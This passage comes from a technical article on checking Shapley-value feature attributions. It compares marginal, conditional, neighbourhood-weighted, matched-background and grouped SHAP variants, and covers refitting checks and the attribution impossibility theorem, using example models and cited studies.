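*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek and colleagues, addresses the choice between marginal and conditional values. Rozenfeld summarises its position as using marginal values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data. The table states these two questions more exactly and repeats the attributions of the two sensors.

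| Rule | Question it answers | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How does the output respond when someone sets this input and leaves the others to vary as usual? | 202, −200 | 2, 0 |
| Conditional | How does the expected prediction change when someone learns this feature's value? | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| ManifoldShap, 1.5-degree region | How does the output respond to setting this input, counting only inputs in the region? | 101.5, −99.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
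| Cohort Shapley | How does the average prediction change as the comparison narrows to recorded cases like this one? | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |

An engineer checking whether a program reads a faulty sensor needs marginal Shapley values. So does a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, since changing a feature the model ignores cannot alter the decision. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination needs conditional or cohort Shapley values.

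Attributions that are "true to the data" still explain the model's predictions, so they describe the data accurately only when the model is accurate. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* shows that for a perfect classifier, the conditional value of a coalition is the real probability of the outcome given the kept features. On the drug-use data, it found that conditional attributions, averaged over many people, agreed with the accuracy gained by retraining a random forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which the SHAP package uses when the background data is left out, gave results closer to the marginal ones, so it is no substitute for estimating conditional values.

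### What analysts preferred

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared versions of Shapley values in a study with 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, participants judged whether a case was risky, using a model's score and usually a chart of the four largest attributions. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The study varied the Shapley rule behind the chart and kept the rest of the screen the same.

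Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. Their odds of rating its explanations "clear" instead of "confusing" were 1.52 times the average across all versions, compared with 1.23 times for the conditional rule and 1.18 times for the ordinary marginal rule. The joint-marginal version draws each absent feature separately from its own column, so it breaks the relations among absent features as well as their relations to the kept ones. The explanations rated clearest therefore came from less realistic inputs than the ordinary marginal rule uses. The study suggests that explanations tied to the model alone may be easier to follow.

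The comparison was somewhat unfair to conditional values, because some of what participants saw as conditional explanations was approximation error. To respond quickly enough, the system used a neural network trained to imitate each kind of attribution. The network's top feature matched that of a careful calculation in 82% of cases for joint-marginal values and 80% for marginal values, but only 63% for conditional values.

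No version of the explanations reliably made decisions more accurate. Conditional explanations raised reported confidence the most, multiplying the odds of higher confidence by 1.58 compared with no explanation, but they left the odds of a correct decision almost unchanged, at a factor of 0.99.

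## Comparing attributions across backgrounds and refitted models

Another way to test an explanation is to change one part of the calculation and run it again. The easiest parts to change are the background data and the fitted model. An attribution that depends on extrapolated predictions will often change when either one does. But attributions also change for harmless reasons, so a user has to look at the size and pattern of the changes.

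### Moving the background closer

For the temperature model $f=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)$, the attributions depend strongly on the background. The table gives the two sensors' attributions for the explained row (2, 2), each computed with a single background row.

| Background row | Prediction minus base value | $f$ | $f$, clipped | $g=x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 303, −300 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
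| (1, 1) | 1 | 101, −100 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| (1.9, 1.9) | 0.1 | 10.1, −10 | 1.55, −1.45 | 0.1, 0 |

For $f$, the attributions shrink as the background row gets closer, so someone could make the explanation look reasonable by picking a close row. But the difference to be explained also shrinks, so the cancellation ratio is 201 in all three rows of the table.

The clipped model passed every check on its predictions but fails this one. Its attributions match those of $g$ with the distant background row. With the close row, two attributions of about 1.5 account for a difference of 0.1, and the ratio rises to 30. The clipped model still jumps between its lowest and highest output when the sensors differ by a tenth of a degree.

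If a model's predictions change smoothly, its attributions approach zero as the background approaches the explained row. Attributions that stay large point to an abrupt change in the predictions near that row. The change may be genuine, as in a model that rejects every applicant under 18, so the user should check whether it also occurs between real rows.

A user who has saved the hybrid predictions can compute single-row attributions like these without running the model again.

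Lee and colleagues consider the choice between the training set and the full dataset negligible as long as the two have the same distribution. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference row, and that choosing zeros, means or medians as the background can fundamentally change the attributions.

A background can also give stable attributions that differ from those computed with the full training set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested cluster centres as the background on a large credit dataset, and the attributions barely changed from run to run. But their average distance from the full-data attributions was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples of 100 rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than a randomised benchmark in 89% of comparisons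 with cluster centres and 6% with random samples.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues turn the choice of distance into a dial. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps all the background rows but gives more weight to those near the explained row:

$$v_\sigma(S)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,f\bigl(x_S,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

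$D$ is the distance between the two rows on the absent features, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall as $D$ grows. A very large $\sigma$ gives the ordinary marginal values. For the two sensors and the original three background rows, $\sigma=1$ puts nearly all the weight on (1, 1), and the attributions for $f$ shrink from 202 and −200 to about 106 and −105.

Changing the bandwidth $\sigma$ changes only the weights, so the same hybrid predictions can be reused for every bandwidth. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting each attribution against $\sigma$. The base value also changes with $\sigma$, because it becomes the average prediction near the explained row. To compare bandwidths, the researchers divide the attributions by their standard deviation or by the sum of their absolute values.

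A sign change on such a plot can reflect a real local pattern. In one example, a boosted-tree model predicts daily bike rentals for a day with a scaled temperature of 0.82, well above the median of 0.50. The attribution of temperature is positive with the ordinary background and negative with a narrow one. The correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 across all days but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. The negative correlation is weak, but it fits the explanation that warmth stops increasing rentals on very hot days.

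Neighbourhood SHAP can also reveal when a model behaves differently away from the data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic inputs and from an unrelated column for all others. For ten randomly chosen people, the unrelated column had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP attributions at $\sigma=0.5$, while KernelSHAP gave race a smaller share.

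With a narrow bandwidth, a few rows determine the result, so the attributions become noisy, especially where data are sparse. One safeguard is to choose $\sigma$ so that the closest quarter of the rows carries at most three-quarters of the weight. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly selects background rows by their weighted cosine similarity to the anomaly being explained. It argues that this preserves the relations between features, but using similar rows only reduces mismatches between features and doesn't eliminate them.

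### Matching the background on driver age

Rozenfeld tested a matched background on about 680,000 French motor liability policies. Each policy has a bonus-malus score between 50 and 230, where 100 is the reference level and a lower score is better. Most drivers over 35 have scores near 50. Drivers aged 18 to 23 are mostly near 100, because it takes time to move away from the reference level. An ordinary background therefore produces many 18-year-olds with a score of 50, a combination that is possible but rare in the training data.

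The data had nine usable features. Rozenfeld dropped population density, which almost duplicated the area code, and trained gradient-boosted trees on 80% of the policies to predict the logarithm of claim frequency. From the remaining policies, Rozenfeld drew 50 for each age from 18 to 80, which gave 3,150 rows to explain. SHAP's permutation explainer computed two sets of attributions for these rows. The first used the standard background. The second, which Rozenfeld calls stratified Shapley values, used a random sample of training policies whose drivers were the same age as the driver being explained.

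Matching strongly changed the bonus-malus attributions, raising them for older drivers and lowering them for younger ones. The attributions of the other features, apart from age itself, hardly changed. This makes sense because only the bonus-malus score was strongly correlated with age.

The difference alone isn't evidence of extrapolation, because a model without interactions would produce the same pattern. In such a model, the score's attribution is its contribution minus the average contribution in the background. Suppose each point adds 0.01 to the prediction, and the average score is 60 overall and 95 among 18-year-olds. For an 18-year-old with a score of 95, the score's attribution is 0.35 with the ordinary background and 0 with the matched one. The model has made no strange predictions, and the attribution changes because the comparison is now with other 18-year-olds.

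Rozenfeld also found that, at any given score, the matched attributions were higher for older drivers, and inferred a strong interaction between age and score. This doesn't follow either, because the average score falls with age. An older driver's score is therefore compared with a lower average, even if the model simply adds the two effects.

A comparison within one age group would be more informative, but Rozenfeld does not make one. If the model has no interactions, matching shifts the score's attribution by the same amount for every driver of that age, 0.35 in the example. If the shift varies by more than sampling noise, the score must interact with other features, and the model's predictions for rare combinations could affect the attribution.

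In the matched attributions, a few very young drivers with a score of 50 stood out for their extremely low bonus-malus attributions. They had not stood out in the ordinary attributions. Rozenfeld suggests that they may be exceptionally safe drivers or errors in the data.

As a side effect, matching on age gives age an attribution of exactly zero, because every background row has the same age as the explained row and replacing it changes nothing. The influence of age moves into the base value, which then differs between age groups. It was close to the ordinary base value for drivers over 27 but far from it for younger drivers.

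To recover age's attribution, Rozenfeld assumes that age affects the bonus-malus score and not the reverse. Age then receives the whole difference between the two base values:

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\phi_0(\text{age group})-\phi_0(\text{all drivers}).$$

The attributions again start from a common base value and add up to the prediction. Age's attribution now also includes the part of its effect that works through the score. For very young drivers, it was similar to the ordinary attribution. Between the ages of 30 and 40, the ordinary attributions dipped below zero, but the new ones did not show this dip.

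The result depends on a causal assumption that the data cannot supply. In Rozenfeld's two-feature spline example, $X_2$ gets an attribution of 0 if $X_1$ determines $X_2$, and −4.0 if $X_2$ determines the sign of $X_1$. Rozenfeld shows that these values equal the example's causal Shapley values, which normally require conditional averages. Whether this holds for larger models is an open question.

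Matching also requires enough rows at each value, a requirement that is easy to meet for driver age in a dataset of this size but often impossible for a continuous feature. Matching prevents only the mismatches that involve the matched feature.

### Refitting the model

Unlike changing the background, refitting the model can change its prediction for a given hybrid row, even when its predictions for real rows stay almost the same. A user can refit with a new random seed, a new sample of training rows or a different type of model, and discard any refit that is clearly less accurate. The explained rows, background rows and coalitions should stay fixed.

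Refitting a model with new seeds alone may not reveal unstable attributions. When Caraker and colleagues switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, 50 runs with different seeds produced identical feature rankings. When they instead fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, the order of 45 pairs of features was unstable.

If two models differ by at most $\delta$ on every row that SHAP evaluates, an attribution computed from all coalitions can differ by at most $2\delta$, which parallels the bound for ManifoldShap. So if an attribution changes by more than twice the largest difference between the models' predictions for the real rows used, the models must disagree more on some hybrid row than on any of those real rows. $f$ and $g$ make identical predictions for the real rows, yet each attribution differs by 200, so the change must come from hybrid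 rows.

Conditional values offer a second comparison. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, with conditional attributions $\phi_j^{(1)}$ and $\phi_j^{(2)}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j\bigl(\phi_j^{(1)}-\phi_j^{(2)}\bigr)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl(f_1(X)-f_2(X)\bigr)^2,$$

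where both averages are over real data. Two models with nearly the same predictions therefore have nearly the same conditional attributions. They also prove that marginal values have no such limit when the dependence between two features is strong enough. If refitting changes the marginal values a lot and the conditional values very little, the models disagree mainly on hybrid rows. In practice, errors in the estimated conditional values blur this comparison.

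The user also needs to know how much of the change comes from the explanation method itself. Caraker and colleagues measured this with neural networks trained on a breast-cancer dataset, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. Across 20 networks, 380 pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept one network and redrew only the background rows, 47 pairs changed order that often with 50 rows, and 18 did with 200 rows.

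*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* varied the model seed and the background seed separately on four datasets. Refitting the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling 100 background rows on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

### Different types of model

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings across tree-based, linear and neural models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons where both models gave the same answer, the rank correlation between their attributions was below 0.5. The disagreement was mostly between models of different types.

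"The same answer" here means the same yes-or-no label, so one model might have given a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Their attributions would then have to add up to different totals.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models cannot. Interactions can cause such a gap without any extrapolation. In the courier example, every hybrid row is a real delivery. The model that multiplies parcels by floors predicts 12 minutes, with 3 attributed to parcels and 5 to floors. A linear regression fitted to the same four deliveries predicts 10 minutes, with 2 attributed to parcels and 4 to floors. Both models would label this delivery, and only this one, as taking more than eight minutes.

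Thackshanaramana also argues that tree models with matching predictions converge to the same attributions as the data grow. This doesn't follow for marginal SHAP values of dependent features, because models can converge on real rows and still differ on hybrid ones. In the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between XGBoost models. Such a swap would barely change a rank correlation over 30 features.

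### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- *Faithful*: the ranking follows the order of the attributions in the model it explains.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every refit.
- *Complete*: the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

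Suppose one fit gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, and another fit does the reverse. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for both fits, but a faithful ranking would place $k$ above $j$ for the second fit. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

The proof's practical importance depends on how often such pairs occur. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any two features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 swapped places in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

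One unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and the pair need not include the most important feature. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, which partly explains why large datasets nearly always counted as unstable. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also raise the estimate. A pair that truly swaps 5% of the time will swap in at least three of 20 models about 8% of the time, and a large dataset may have many such pairs.

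The theorem doesn't involve hybrid rows and holds for any importance score. Caraker and colleagues say the instability comes from having many equally good models, not from extrapolation. Their sample code supports this, since it runs TreeExplainer without background data and so uses the path-dependent version, which builds no hybrid rows. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports similar instability for methods other than SHAP, including gradient-based ones. Near-optimal models that differed only in their random starting point often had markedly different attributions.

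Two features easily swap places in a ranking when they are correlated and about equally important. Correlation alone doesn't make the ranking unstable. In a set of Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, but the features in each pair kept their order because one was clearly more important than the other.

### Near-ties and extrapolation

A change in the size of attributions is therefore better evidence of extrapolation than a change in their ranking, which is weak evidence. Suppose one fit gives the two sensors attributions of 1.02 and 0.98, and another gives 0.98 and 1.02. The ranking reverses, but each attribution moves by only 0.04. A change from 202 and −200 to 2 and 0 keeps the ranking by signed value but reveals a large disagreement about rows in which the sensors differ.

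Sometimes collinearity and extrapolation together make attributions unstable. For example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every real row, but the first gives the two features attributions of 2 and 0, while the second gives them 0 and 2. Neither model makes an extreme prediction, but for the hybrid row (2, −1) the first predicts 2 and the second predicts −1. Because the features are so correlated, there are no real rows that distinguish the models.

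Caraker and colleagues also prove that conditional values can change order between fits if two features have equal effects and equivalent causal positions. Miroshnikov and colleagues' bound still applies, so if the predictions barely change, the conditional values can change only slightly, even if their order changes. Caraker and colleagues' simulation doesn't test conditional values, because it uses TreeExplainer's interventional mode, which computes marginal ones, and they acknowledge that this mode is not a definitive test.

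To reduce swaps in feature rankings between refits, DASH averages the absolute attributions of many refitted models and treats nearly equal features as tied. For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate of swaps fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and to zero for averages of 50. The zero may mean little, since there were only 50 models to draw from. Averaging can also hide extrapolation, because errors that differ in direction from fit to fit cancel out. The average describes the training procedure as a whole rather than any one model, such as the one that rejected a particular applicant.

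Agreement between refits is weak evidence that an explanation is sound, because models of the same type can share a fault. Hooker and Mentch's random forests, for example, consistently gave too much importance to correlated features.

### Treating dependent features as one

Grouping features that belong together tests whether a large attribution comes from separating them. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features, so each coalition keeps or replaces each group as a whole. Five groups need 32 coalitions, however many features they contain.

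Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent of one another, their marginal and conditional attributions are equal. The hybrid rows, which combine whole groups, then have the same distribution as real data.

Grouping can also expose a false attribution to an unrelated feature. Suppose the temperature model is

$$f=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)^2x_3,$$

where $x_3$ is independent of the sensors and equals −1 or 1 equally often. In real rows the sensors agree, so $x_3$ has no effect. For the explained row (2, 2, 1), with the same three background readings as before, the attributions are:

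| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | −5.8 | −7.8 | 15.6 |
| Sensors grouped | 2 (joint) | | 0 |

The feature that never matters in real rows has the largest attribution unless the sensors are grouped. Adding the sensors' separate attributions would not help, since they sum to −13.6. Jullum and colleagues prove that this sum equals the group's attribution if the groups are independent and the model has no interactions between them. A real interaction between groups can also make the sum differ from the group's attribution, so a difference is a reason to inspect the hybrid rows but does not prove a fault.

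Correlations can miss nonlinear dependence, so Miroshnikov and colleagues group features using a measure based on mutual information, which can detect it. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest trying several groupings. Grouping loses detail, because a joint attribution cannot show which sensor in the group the model uses.

### What each pattern suggests

Comparing marginal with conditional values is the easiest check to misread. The two rules define different quantities, so their values differ even for $g=x_1$, which predicts sensibly everywhere.

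| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions change when only the random sample of background rows changes | Sampling noise | Use more background rows |
| Attributions shrink in step with the gap between prediction and base value as the background gets closer | Normal behaviour, though $f$ does this too | The cancellation ratio |
| Attributions stay large with a very close background | An abrupt change near the explained row | Whether real rows show the same change |
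| A sign changes when nearby rows get more weight | A local pattern or extrapolation | The trend among nearby real rows |
| Matching on one feature shifts another's attribution equally for all rows in a group | A different comparison group | Nothing further for extrapolation |
| Correlated features swap ranks between refits, but their attributions barely change | A near-tie | Report the features jointly |
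| An attribution changes between refits by more than twice the largest difference in real predictions | Disagreement on hybrid rows | The saved hybrid predictions |
| Different types of model disagree | Different interactions, extrapolation or both | Whether the features are dependent |
| Large opposing attributions disappear when the features form a group | Separating the features caused them | Hybrid rows that split the group |
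| Marginal and conditional values disagree | Dependent features, with or without extrapolation | Predictions for hybrid rows |
| Nothing changes | No sign of trouble, though all the fits may share a fault | Distance of the hybrid rows from the data |
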